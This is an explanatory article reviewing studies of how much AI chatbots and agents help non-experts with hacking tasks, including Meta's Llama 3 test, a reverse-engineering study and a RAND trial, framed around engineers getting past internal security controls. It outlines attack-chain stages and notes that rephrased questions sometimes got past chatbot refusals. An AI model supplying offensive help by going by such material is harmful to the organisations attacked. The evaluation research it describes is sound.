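# How Much AI Helps Non-Experts with Hacking Tasks, and What This Shows about Engineering Staff and Internal Security Controls

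## What uplift means and how it is measured

Uplift is the difference in performance between people who have AI help with a task and comparable people who do not. Since 2024, a few research groups have measured it for hacking by having people try to break into deliberately vulnerable computers with and without an AI model. The results matter to any company that writes software, because its engineers have legitimate access to its systems but most have no experience of attacking one. If that lack of skill is part of what keeps their access from being dangerous, the company needs to know whether AI now supplies the skill.

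Such an engineer would have to get past the company's internal security controls, which limit what people inside an organisation can reach, change or remove, and record what they do. An engineer's account may give access to the code for one product but not to the customer database. A change to running software may need a colleague's approval. The most sensitive machines may be on a separate network, and the passwords that programs use may be kept in a store that few people can read. Other controls detect misuse instead of blocking it. Logs tie each action to a named account, and monitoring software raises an alarm when someone copies an unusual volume of files. A firewall facing the internet does little to stop the engineer, who is already behind it.

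### Uplift as a number

The simplest measure of uplift is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it. If, for example, 20% of people complete an exercise unaided and 30% complete it with AI, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The same result is also a 50% relative increase, since 30 is 1.5 times 20. The relative figure sounds larger and doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 2% to 3% is also a 50% increase, though only one more person in a hundred succeeded.

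The hacking studies use both styles. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial by the research organisation RAND, gives results in percentage points. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests of Meta's Llama 3 models, reports that inexperienced participants completed "22% more phases" with AI help. That figure alone doesn't show how many phases they completed without it.

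Besides measuring how many people succeed, researchers time them, count the steps they finish, or grade their written explanations. AI help might make people faster without making more of them succeed, so the same study can find uplift on one measure but not another.

Researchers disagree about what "uplift" means. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts with experience of human uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), and they call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of the studies find that AI access does not improve performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses among leading organisations. A RAND paper counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute ties the term to harmful acts by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences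 between versions of a model, without measuring human performance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the notion is too poorly defined to test statistically, so researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. This is a good reason to avoid yes-or-no verdicts, but someone deciding how far to trust a company's controls still needs some idea of the size of the effect. Here, uplift means the difference AI access makes to human performance, which can be zero or negative.

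The difference also depends on what help the comparison group had. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described some studies in which that group could use only internet search or other non-AI tools, and others in which it could consult human experts. Wan and colleagues let people without the AI use search engines, so their finding of no significant uplift means only that Llama 3 was not clearly more helpful than Google and Bing.

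### Flags, attack chains and penetration tests

Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format. Every team receives the same set of challenges, each with a description and some material to work on, such as a program, a recording of network traffic or a vulnerable website. Each challenge contains a hidden "flag", often a secret string of text, which a player who finds the weakness can recover and submit for points. CTFs range in difficulty from contests for schoolchildren to the DEF CON competition for experts. Researchers like them because success is unambiguous and the damage stays inside a sandbox.

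Some challenges are a single puzzle. Others require an attack chain, a sequence in which each step depends on the one before. Wan and colleagues list four steps:

- scanning the network to learn which machines and services respond
- identifying a weakness in one of them
- exploiting that weakness, which typically gives the attacker a foothold, meaning the ability to run commands on one machine
- escalating privileges, from an ordinary account's rights to an administrator's

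*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consulting firm Booz Allen, divides the chain into seven stages, which include stealing credentials and moving on to other machines. It tests AI models both with and without credentials at the start. The test with credentials is closer to an engineer's position, since an engineer already has a working account.

The chance of completing a chain is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. Someone with a 70% chance at each of four steps finishes 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If AI help raises the chance at every step to 80%, the completion rate rises to 41%, so an uplift of 10 points per step produces an uplift of 17 points over the whole chain. But if almost nobody passes one of the steps unaided and the AI doesn't help with it, the completion rate stays near zero however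 much the AI helps with the others. This is why several studies report steps completed as well as chains completed, and why the two measures can show different amounts of uplift.

A penetration test is an authorised, open-ended attempt to break into a network and report its weaknesses, with no flag to capture. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Automation* that the tester has to choose which paths to pursue, judge whether the evidence supports a finding, and stay within the part of the network that the client has agreed to. In their study, security experts graded each finding from 8 points for complete control of a machine or its main function down to 1 for information with no demonstrated impact. The researchers also counted every action against machines that were off limits. This kind of test is closer to real work than a CTF, but the score depends partly on the graders'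 judgement.

CTFs generally lack an active defender, a person or system that watches for an attack and responds while it is under way. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests now need one. This gap is serious for internal controls because half of their function is to record activity and raise alarms, and an alarm has no effect in an exercise where nobody is monitoring for it.

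### Chatbots and agents

The "AI help" in these studies comes from either a chatbot or an agent, and the two work very differently. With a chatbot, the person describes the problem, reads the answer, types or pastes every command and reports back what happened. An agent does those things itself. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the agent reasons about the next step, runs a command, reads the output and repeats the process until it submits the right flag or exhausts its budget. The person may do little more than set the goal and step in occasionally.

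Whether the AI is a chatbot or an agent matters a great deal for a novice. To get much out of a chatbot, a person has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and pass on the relevant details from a screen of output, all of which are easier for someone who already knows the field. An agent takes over much of this work. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), which covers competitions held from 2023 to 2025, describes formats ranging from people writing prompts by hand to agents that run with no human decisions, and notes that it is difficult to tell whether gains come from the model or from the person's skill with tools. A result from a 2025 chatbot is therefore a poor guide to what the same person could do with a 2026 agent, even on the same exercise.

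### How the studies make their comparisons

Random assignment is the best way to show that AI access caused a difference. Researchers choose at random who gets the AI, so skill, motivation and past experience differ between the groups only by chance. Aguirre and colleagues randomly assigned AI access among 157 participants.

Luck still matters when groups are small, as they usually are in this field. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the invented rise from 20% to 30% at the customary 5% significance threshold. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants across all groups. So "no statistically significant uplift" from a trial of that size is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Showing that novices gain more than experts requires a sample about four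 times as large as the basic effect does, according to *Principles and Guidelines*.

Trials of AI also have problems that drug trials mostly avoid. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that patients who are not given a drug probably cannot get it, whereas someone in a no-AI group with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Participants know whether they have the AI, which may change how hard they try. Developers sometimes update a model halfway through a study. And if an exercise is so hard that almost nobody in either group finishes it, the measured uplift will be close to zero even if the AI helped with all the earlier steps.

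A second approach is to test the same people twice, once with AI and once without, so that differences in ability between people affect the result less. The weakness is that people may do better the second time because they have practised. Wan and colleagues had everyone work without AI first and then with it, on a different challenge of similar difficulty, and they acknowledge that people may have reused what they learned in the first hour. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) handled this better in *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of people working out what compiled programs do. They chose at random which of two challenges came with AI, put the challenges in random order, and made them different enough that solving one should give little help with the other.

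Yu and colleagues paired 40 people, mainly by penetration testing experience and secondarily by experience with AI, then randomly chose which member of each pair would have the AI. Matching makes it less likely that most of the experienced testers in a small study will end up in one group by chance. The design would be much weaker without random assignment, because people who are similar on the measured traits can still differ on others.

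Observing competitions can show in detail what people hand over to an AI and where they go wrong. Tang and colleagues followed 41 players through a 24-hour contest and analysed 2,299 chat messages. All 41 had the assistant, so the study has no unaided group for comparison and cannot produce an uplift figure. Players who were skilled with AI scored higher, but the study cannot establish that this skill was the cause, since those players may have differed in other ways.

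Finally, researchers can test a model with no human participant. The UK's AI Security Institute does this with 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from nontechnical to expert, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Such tests are easy to repeat for each new model, unlike trials with human participants, but they measure capability rather than uplift. A novice might not be able to get the same performance from a chatbot that scores well, and might still benefit from one that scores poorly, since people and models can get stuck in different places. Tang and colleagues found that humans could manage some challenges that were hard for agents, and vice versa.

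### Better, expert, or unnecessary

The claims "AI helps novices", "AI turns novices into experts" and "anyone can now do this" are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

Uplift measures whether novices do better with AI than other novices do without it. For example, if AI raises novices' success rate from 10% to 25% while experts succeed 70% of the time, the novices succeed two and a half times as often but are still far below expert level.

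To show that novices reach expert level, researchers have to give experts the same exercise and decide whether the experts get AI too. Basque and colleagues included both groups, and report that novices with AI matched the experts' rate of comprehension while experts gained little from it. This pattern, in which AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones, is called skill levelling. An exercise that is too easy will also make the groups look equal, because once nearly everyone succeeds, the experts can't show what else they know. Matching experts at one task, such as understanding a program, also doesn't show that novices can match them across a whole attack chain.

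Once agents could do most of the work, it became unclear whether a skilled person was needed at all. Researchers can test this by comparing an agent working nearly alone with the same agent used by a novice and by an expert. Sperisen and colleagues came close to testing an agent alone when they gave the RAND trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Yu and colleagues also ran their agent by itself on the network that their human testers attacked. Where an agent succeeds alone, uplift is essentially the agent's success rate minus the unaided novice's, and the novice has not learned anything. The person supplies only a goal and a starting point, and an engineer with a company account already has the starting point.

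## Meta's 2024 test with 62 of its own employees

Early accounts of hacking with ChatGPT came mostly from experts, who knew what to ask it. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, which the Atlantic Council think tank published in February 2024, describes a small test of beginners. In June 2023, four people spent a week on online games that teach basic hacking skills. Three had never written code, and the fourth had three years' experience. On each level, they got help either from GPT-3.5 or from Google Search and other websites.

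ChatGPT was good at supplying single commands, such as one to find a particular file, and participants found this much faster than searching. It was less useful on open-ended problems, and it often declined questions that sounded like hacking, although rephrasing sometimes worked. The bigger problem was that beginners couldn't tell when it was wrong. It once returned a "reversed" string with 25 of the 30 characters in the right place, including those at both ends, which made the error easy to miss. One participant spent more than an hour following a wrong value. Four people are too few to measure uplift, but the experiment shows how a chatbot can slow a novice down.

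The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), now the AI Security Institute (AISI), instead worked with experts at the security firm Trail of Bits, who divided a cyberattack into separate tasks and scored language models on each one against expert performance. They concluded that models might make a novice faster or more capable in "a limited number of tasks". The experts judged the models but did not measure what people could do without them. The institute's example was making a convincing fake social media profile, which could help with disinformation but does not involve breaking into a computer system.

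### Participants and procedure

Wan and colleagues tested people directly, and on a larger scale. Meta advertised the study in internal interest groups, some of them about security, and 141 employees volunteered. Of these, 97 were eligible because they worked full time, were familiar with the Linux terminal and lived in a country where Meta had approved the research. The researchers scheduled 85 of them, and 62 completed both halves of a session.

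Fewer than half of the volunteers appear in the results, and people who volunteer for a hacking exercise are probably more interested in hacking than their colleagues. Each of the 62 worked one hour with the model and one hour without it, so the missing volunteers affect the comparison between those hours less than they affect who the results apply to.

The researchers sorted participants by self-reported experience. The criteria for the expert group included professional work in attacking systems, practice in CTFs that simulate penetration tests, and practical hacking certificates. Everyone else counted as a novice, which could have included an engineer who worked only on defence. Each group had 31 people, and participants did not know which group they were in.

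Each session lasted two and a half hours. Participants first spent an hour attacking one machine using a search engine. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent an hour attacking a second machine using the search engine and Llama 3 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models. The model had no moderation, so refusals should have been less of an obstacle than they were for DFRLab's participants. The chatbot had no connection to the hacking environment. Participants didn't know which model they were using and got no advice on how to use it.

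Both targets were Linux machines on Hack The Box, a service that hosts deliberately vulnerable computers for practice. Most users rate them in the three easiest of the site's ten difficulty categories. Participants received the target's network address and an attacking machine with hacking tools preinstalled. Their goal was to run commands as "root", the administrator account that has full control of a Linux system. The researchers withheld the machines' names to make published solutions harder to find. They also randomised the order of the machines so that the easier one would not always come in the same hour.

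The study measured progress across the four phases of the attack chain described earlier, from scanning the network to escalating privileges. Participants timed themselves, and the study lead checked their claims against records of what they had typed, applying a stricter standard than theirs. For example, participants could report that they had identified a vulnerability once they had an idea of what to attack, but the study lead gave credit only if they had found the correct weakness or credential. This was a sensible precaution because a chatbot's confident answer can easily convince a beginner that a wrong lead is correct.

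### Seven more phases

The novices did somewhat better in the hour with the model and the experts slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

| Measure | Novices (31) | Experts (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed with the model | 22% more (from 32 to 39) | 6% fewer |
| p-value for the difference between the two hours | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Average time saved on phases completed in both hours | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
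| Said they learned faster with the model | 22 people | 17 people |
| Said the model reduced mental effort | 22 people | 13 people |

The 22% increase was a gain of only just under 6 percentage points in the share of possible phases that novices completed. With four phases each, the 31 novices could have completed 124 in an hour. They completed 32 without the model (25.8%) and 39 with it (31.5%). The average rose from 1.0 phases per novice to 1.3, so many got little further than scanning the network, if that far.

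The p-values come from a log-rank test, which compares how quickly people complete phases as well as how many they complete. A value of 0.34 means that if the two hours were equivalent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. This is far from proving uplift, but it doesn't rule it out, because the test could detect only large effects, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

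Meta was less careful about this distinction in its summaries. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's main paper on the models, reports "insignificant uplift" for both novices and experts. A reader could easily think the researchers had measured the effect precisely and found it tiny. Wan and colleagues write in their appendix that they cannot soundly attribute the difference to the model, chance or bias in the design.

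The time savings also need some caution because they cover only people who completed the same phase in both hours, which leaves out anyone who got stuck in either hour. According to Wan and colleagues, the phases that novices may have finished faster with the model wouldn't have taken them much longer without it.

No novice took full control of a machine by completing all four phases within an hour, with or without the model, even though the novices were technically trained, the machines were easy, and the model was large and unmoderated. This is the clearest result in the study, and it doesn't depend on comparing the hour with the model to the hour without it. A longer time limit might have changed the result, and with only 31 novices, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to roughly 10%.

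### Feeling helped and being helped

The novices liked the model more than one would expect from their scores. Twenty-two of the 31 (71%) said they had learned faster or more efficiently with it, and 16 said it had helped them reach their goals "quite a bit" or "a lot". Experts were less enthusiastic, and some complained that it was poor at picking specific exploits to try or that it slowed them down with more help than they needed.

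After correcting for the number of questions asked, Wan and colleagues found only one statistically significant survey result, that novices reported less mental effort. This may well be a real benefit, and it could keep a tired beginner from giving up during a longer attempt, but it is not the same as getting further into a machine.

How much people thought the model had helped them reach their goals was also almost unrelated to how much time they saved. The correlation was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This may be partly because the survey asked participants to compare an hour with the model to an earlier hour without it. They had already had some practice by the second hour, and they may have credited the chatbot with what they had learned on their own. One of DFRLab's participants had a related worry, describing ChatGPT as approachable but "kind of a false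 comfort".

### Why the order matters

The model was only ever available in the second hour. Any difference between the hours therefore combines two things:

measured difference = effect of the model + effect of coming second

Novices completed seven more phases with the model than without it. The study had no group that worked without the model in both hours, so its data can't show how much of that difference came from the model. If an hour's practice alone would have added seven phases, the model added nothing. If tiredness and time pressure would have reduced the novices' total by five phases, the model added twelve, or almost 10 percentage points.

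Practice in the first hour would make the model look more helpful than it was. Participants could get used to the attacking machine, try out the tools and learn what an attack involves. The two targets called for different approaches, but some of this experience would still carry over. The break was short, so people also began the second hour already warmed up.

Other influences would make the model look worse. Some early sessions overran, and people with meetings afterwards may have felt rushed in the second hour, even though everyone got the full 60 minutes. One participant reported waiting for the model to finish its answers because the researchers might want the complete text. One answer that Wan and colleagues reproduce took 37 seconds to generate, and ten answers of that length would take about six minutes. Participants may also have been tired.

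The order could even explain why novices improved and experts didn't, a pattern that looks like skill levelling. Novices had much more to learn from the first hour than experts did, while both groups could get tired or run late. So the novices' scores might have risen while the experts' stayed flat or fell slightly, even if the model had no effect.

Randomising the machines doesn't solve this problem, because it balances the difficulty of the tasks but doesn't change whether the AI comes first or second. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a study of people checking health claims, had the same flaw in reverse. Participants in its two AI groups always judged four claims with AI help and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the other. The researchers had shuffled the claims, but they still couldn't separate the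 effect of losing AI help from that of practice, fatigue or anything else that changed between the first four claims and the last four.

The usual remedy is to give half of the participants the AI first. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a programming experiment that varied both the order of the two tasks and whether people worked with or without AI first. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the four resulting sequences. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of people doing defensive security tasks with a language model, used both orders for detecting phishing emails. For the harder task of spotting network intrusions, its researchers kept a fixed order because they worried about tiring participants.

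Alternating the order can introduce its own bias. Someone who starts with the AI may learn a technique from it and use it in the unaided hour, which would make the AI look less useful than it was. Drug trials can often avoid this kind of problem by waiting between treatments until the first drug has left the body. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that this is often impractical in software research because participants would have to unlearn what they had learned. They reviewed 67 experiments in which people tried several methods in different orders, and found that only about 36% properly accounted for learning or exhaustion in their analysis. About 3% included carryover from one method to the next in their statistical models. Meta's researchers at least listed the order of the two hours among their limitations.

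Separate groups avoid most of these difficulties, and Meta used them in another test of the same models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a study in which two-person teams spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3. That study also found no significant uplift, and practice on an earlier task couldn't have affected the result. However, separate groups need more people, and the hacking study was already smaller than Wan and colleagues wanted because of shortages of volunteers, supervisors and Hack The Box accounts.

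### Ordinary technical staff on unfamiliar machines

Wan and colleagues list the use of Meta employees as a limitation, since employees may not resemble typical attackers. For a company worried about its own engineers, this is an advantage, because few uplift studies could recruit participants more like them. The novices were full-time technical staff at an AI developer who were comfortable with a Linux terminal but had no offensive security experience.

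Their task was less representative. They attacked machines they had never seen, knowing only a network address. An engineer at work knows how some of the company's systems fit together, has an account on them, and isn't limited to an hour. But the task was easier in other ways, because the practice machines had been built with weaknesses for people to find and nobody was watching for an attack.

An engineer may also not need to complete the first three phases. They end with a foothold, which engineers routinely have on at least some company machines. The fourth phase, privilege escalation, is closer to what an engineer would need to do to get around internal controls. No novice completed it in either hour, so the study can't show whether the model made it easier.

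The model in the test, Llama 3 405B, is now very old by the standards of the field. When Wan and colleagues let it attack a Windows machine by itself, it could scan the network but failed at every attempt to exploit a weakness. Participants still had to supply most of the skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best models of 2023 at the level of tasks for someone with under a year's experience, and reports that in 2025 models began completing tasks that typically require ten years or more. Agents have since changed what a novice has to contribute. The results from the hour without AI are less dated, because newer models don't change what people can do without them. In that hour, technical staff at a large AI company completed about a quarter of the phases on easy machines, and none gained administrator control.

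## Novices and experts reading compiled programs with AI help

Many of Meta's novices got little further than scanning and never reached the stage of exploiting a weakness. Finding a weakness in a program often takes reverse engineering, which means working out what the program does without its source code. A person usually has to understand what a program is supposed to do before they can notice where it does something else.

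Programmers write source code with descriptive names and comments, and a compiler translates it into processor instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 246 papers on AI and reverse engineering, explains that this translation permanently discards much of the code's meaning. A decompiler can turn the instructions back into something like source code, but without the original names. In an example from Basque and colleagues, a function that decrypts data appears as "sub_2609", with variables called "v4" and "v5".

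*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work. An analyst identifies the type of file, maps its structure, follows its branches and recognises the algorithms it uses. The analyst then works out what input would produce the desired behaviour and builds a tool to generate that input.

### Two programs, one with AI

Basque and colleagues presented their study at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award. The researchers excluded three of the 51 participants, two for empty or irrelevant answers and one for using a forbidden method. That left 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts.

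These novices averaged two years of reverse engineering experience, compared with six for the experts, and the researchers mainly recruited people who had already used language models for this kind of work. Many of Meta's novices, by contrast, had probably never done any reverse engineering.

Each participant studied two programs of 26 functions and a little over 400 lines. One was a server that let only an administrator load files, and the other managed encrypted files for several users. Both had weaknesses that would let an outsider read a protected file. Participants read each program in IDA Pro, a widely used decompiler, and explained in writing how an outsider could read the file, but they did not have to retrieve it themselves. They were limited to static analysis, meaning they could not run the program or watch it in a debugger.

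Participants had AI help with one of the two programs, chosen at random. They could right-click a function to have the AI summarise it, suggest names, identify a known algorithm or look for vulnerabilities, or they could ask questions in a chat box. They chose from models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used them as chatbots rather than agents.

Two researchers independently graded each explanation from 0 to 8. Seven checkpoints were worth a point each, and a fully correct solution earned all 8. The graders agreed on 98% of the individual points. The main measure was the "understanding rate", a participant's score divided by the minutes they spent.

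### A doubled rate

Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it, which Basque and colleagues report as a 98.55% improvement (p = 0.03). The printed rates imply only 75%, but they are rounded, and unrounded rates of 0.074 and 0.037, for example, would give 100%. Experts gained very little, and the change was not statistically significant. The novices' rate with AI also did not differ significantly from the experts' rate with or without AI. The researchers describe this as "matching" the experts in the paper's abstract, but in the slides for their talk they write only that novices "approached" expert levels.

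The AI was most useful for recognising standard algorithms. On 13 functions that implemented one, its suggested names were right 85% of the time, compared with 66% for names people chose themselves. The paper reports this difference as significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, possibly a misprint for 0.04. On 37 other functions, the AI was right 57% of the time and people 65%, but this difference was not significant.

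With AI, experts spent much less time on four functions that implemented common algorithms but much more on two that contained custom logic, which may be why they gained so little.

The grading also favoured the AI's main strength, recognising standard algorithms. Three of the seven checkpoints for the server, and two of the seven for the file manager, required only the name of a standard algorithm. A novice could earn up to three points from the AI's summaries without finding any weakness. The result is still useful, since recognising an algorithm is part of the job, but it is weaker evidence that novices had learned to find flaws.

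### Speed and score

A rate can rise because people understand more or because they finish sooner. Someone who earns 2 points in 10 minutes has a rate of 0.2 points per minute, while someone who earns all 8 in 100 minutes has a rate of 0.08. The first person scores two and a half times as high on the study's main measure but has understood far less. Participants decided when to stop, so this could easily have affected the results. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* (2018) raises a similar objection to a measure psychologists use to combine speed and accuracy, because it is impossible to know whether the two count equally.

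The obvious check is to compare novices' scores with and without AI, but the paper does not report them separately. It gives these averages over all sessions:

| | Novices (24) | Experts (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the server program, out of 8 | 3.79 | 5.38 |
| Score on the file manager, out of 8 | 2.46 | 4.21 |
| Minutes on the server program | 70.7 | 64.6 |
| Minutes on the file manager | 69.9 | 69.3 |

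Elsewhere, the paper says that novices averaged 3.12 points and experts 4.79 on the program they studied *without* AI. But those are also the averages of the two scores in the table, which covers sessions with and without AI. The table must include everyone, because multiplying its average AI query counts by 24 people gives the study's full total of 1,517. The most likely explanation is that the researchers mistakenly reported the overall averages as the unaided ones.

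The same slip would explain another inconsistency. The paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06 in its check of whether the experts were more skilled, but as 0.04 in the main result. The midpoint of 0.04 and 0.07 is 0.055, so 0.06 is plausibly the novices' rate over all their sessions and 0.04 their unaided rate. The experts' 0.08, which appears beside the 0.06, is then probably an overall rate too.

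The label may also be correct, with unaided scores that happened to equal the overall averages. If so, the scores with AI must have been the same too, and the AI made novices faster without improving their understanding. Basque and colleagues keep individual results private to protect participants, so outsiders can't check this, but the average scores with and without AI would show whether the label is correct.

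The table allows a rough estimate even without those averages. Every novice did one program with AI and one without, so their average scores with and without AI must have a midpoint of about 3.1. If the doubled rate came entirely from faster work, novices scored about 3.1 with AI. If it came entirely from better answers, they scored about 4.2 with AI and 2.1 without. These figures are approximate because an average of individual rates is not the same as average score divided by average time. But both estimates with AI are below the experts' overall average of 4.8, which suggests that novices came closer to experts in speed than in understanding.

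### Why "no significant difference" isn't equality

The claim that novices matched experts depends on a statistical test that failed to find a difference. As with Meta's test, the study may have been too small, or its data too variable, to detect one.

Researchers can support a claim of equality with an equivalence test, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026). They first decide how large a gap would matter, for example 0.01 points per minute. They then test whether the data rule out novices being either slower or faster than experts by more than that. If so, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. If not, the question remains open. Basque and colleagues do not report such a test.

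Their study was probably too small for an equivalence test anyway. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calculates that researchers need 28 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large, and 70 per group for a gap of 0.5. Both figures assume that the groups are identical. With 24 per group, the study would have had trouble ruling out even a large advantage for experts.

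Individual results also varied widely. Among people using AI, the ten fastest averaged 0.17 points per minute and the ten slowest averaged 0.02. With that much variation, the difference between two groups of 24 is uncertain by very roughly 0.025 in either direction. The reported rates were 0.07 for novices with AI and 0.08 for experts, so experts could actually be about 50% faster, or novices could be somewhat faster.

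The makeup of those two groups of ten is a better reason to doubt that novices and experts were equal. The top ten had five novices and five experts, but nine of the bottom ten were novices. If the bottom ten had been drawn at random from all 48 people, nine or more would be novices only about once in 200 draws. This isn't a formal test, because the choice of ten is arbitrary, but some novices with AI seem to have worked as fast as good experts while others remained far behind. If the five novices in the top ten worked at that group's typical rate, they alone contributed about half of the novices' average rate.

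As *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (2026) explains, testing for a significant effect within each group does not show whether the effect differs between groups. That requires comparing the effects directly. Basque and colleagues found a gain for novices but none for experts, and they report no direct comparison of the two, so their evidence for skill levelling is weaker than the headline suggests.

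They also relied on non-significant results to argue that the two programs were equally difficult. In the table above, both novices and experts scored more than a point lower on the file manager. They write that 87% of participants found the programs similarly difficult, but in the survey results only 31 of 48 did, or 65%. A difference in difficulty could affect the main result if, by chance, more novices had AI for the easier program. They don't report how many did. Participants made 939 of their 1,517 AI queries on the server program, perhaps because more of them had AI for it or because they had more questions about it.

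### False leads

The AI did the most obvious harm when people asked it to find vulnerabilities. Three participants included a nonexistent buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in their explanations of the server program because the AI had suggested it. They spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions where the AI had reported it. According to the slides by Basque and colleagues, all three then submitted an incorrect solution early. Submitting a wrong answer early reduces both the points earned and the time spent, so the understanding rate partly hides this kind of failure.

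The slides present these cases as three hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. That figure is misleadingly low, because the researchers found the errors in participants' written explanations, which would not include false suggestions participants had rejected. One expert, for example, recalled the AI reporting a different memory flaw that wasn't there. Participants used the vulnerability feature only 34 times, so if all three false leads came from it, about one use in eleven put a non-existent flaw into someone's final answer.

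People who used this feature more tended to score lower. This doesn't prove that the feature lowered their scores, since they may have turned to it because they were already stuck. Several participants also distrusted it. One expert called ChatGPT "really good for code understanding, not good for finding complex vulnerabilities".

Misunderstandings overall were no more common with AI. Twenty of the 96 explanations contained at least one, ten from people with AI and ten from people without it. EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, wrote in a summary that AI suggestions led people to pursue false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions. The paper's figures don't support this, since half of those 20 explanations came from people who had no AI.

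Participants who named and labelled more parts of a program themselves tended to understand it better, but having more AI-created labels was not associated with better understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces a person to decide what a function does, and that people can skip this step when the AI supplies the name. A novice could therefore end up with a labelled program that they still can't explain.

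### From an explanation to an attack

Participants finished once they had explained a weakness, and nobody attacked a running system. An attacker would also have to reach the program over a network, send input that worked, and find out why a first attempt had failed. The study therefore covers part of the second phase of Meta's test, identifying a weakness, but does not cover exploiting it or escalating privileges. The ban on running the programs may also have affected how much the AI helped. With a debugger, participants could have tested the AI's suggestions and dropped the false ones sooner, but novices without AI might also have made more progress.

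The AI tools in the study are already out of date. Benkraouda and colleagues tested newer models as agents on 88 reverse engineering challenges, where an agent had to produce the flag. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62% without human help. It solved 93% of the challenges from picoCTF, an easier collection, and 48% of those from the harder NYU-CTF. The NYU-CTF result is a better guide to skill, since models could reproduce some picoCTF flags from the challenge descriptions alone. On hard challenges, agents usually recovered the program's structure but got stuck on understanding its logic. Giving them a larger budget or making them persist turned only 10% to 15% of failed attempts into successes.

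In *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration* (2026), a post for Hex-Rays, the company that makes IDA Pro, Basque later described how much the work has changed. At a qualifying round for the DEF CON hacking contest, nobody on Basque's team had a decompiler open, because they were all supervising agents that ran it for them. In the team's early experiments, a single agent could fully reverse engineer most of the programs found on an ordinary system. The people still suggested approaches, rejected attacks that didn't work and stepped in when agents got stuck on harder tasks. They were experienced competitors, so the post doesn't show whether a novice could do the same.

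## RAND's randomised trial with 157 participants, 2025 to 2026

Participants in Basque and colleagues' study finished once they could explain a weakness in a program. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a trial from RAND to measure how much AI helps non-experts carry out an attack from beginning to end. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial from September 2025 to January 2026 and published the results in May 2026.

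### Five models and eight hours

The researchers randomly gave about half of the 157 participants access to AI and put the rest in control groups without it. Because the groups were separate, practice can't explain a difference between them, though it could in Meta's test.

RAND's summary of the trial divides participants into novices and "technical participants". Sperisen and colleagues report that some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity. But the trial was about lower-skilled attackers and had no group of expert hackers, so it can't show whether novices with AI reached expert level. An ordinary software engineer would probably be closer to the technical participants than to the novices.

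The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains of different difficulty, each a series of questions. Participants had eight hours, according to Sperisen and colleagues, while Meta's test allowed one hour per machine.

Participants used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots. All five models were much more capable than Llama 3, which Meta's participants used without moderation, but they were commercial products whose developers restrict help with hacking.

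An eight-hour trial also gives the control group plenty of time to secretly use a chatbot, which would make the AI look less useful than it is. If the true uplift were 20 percentage points and one in ten people in the control group secretly used an equally good model, the measured uplift would be 18 points. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested precautions including restricted laptops, monitoring, and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty.

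### A gain on the easiest chain

Nearly all participants failed to complete the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues describe their estimates for completing whole chains as "generally statistically insignificant". They treat the larger gain for novices as limited evidence that AI narrows skill gaps.

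The summary reports the 18-point gain but omits the number of novices, their completion rate without AI and a confidence interval. Depending on the rate without AI, the gain could mean that AI nearly tripled the completion rate (from 10% to 28%, for example) or raised it by just over a third (from 50% to 68%).

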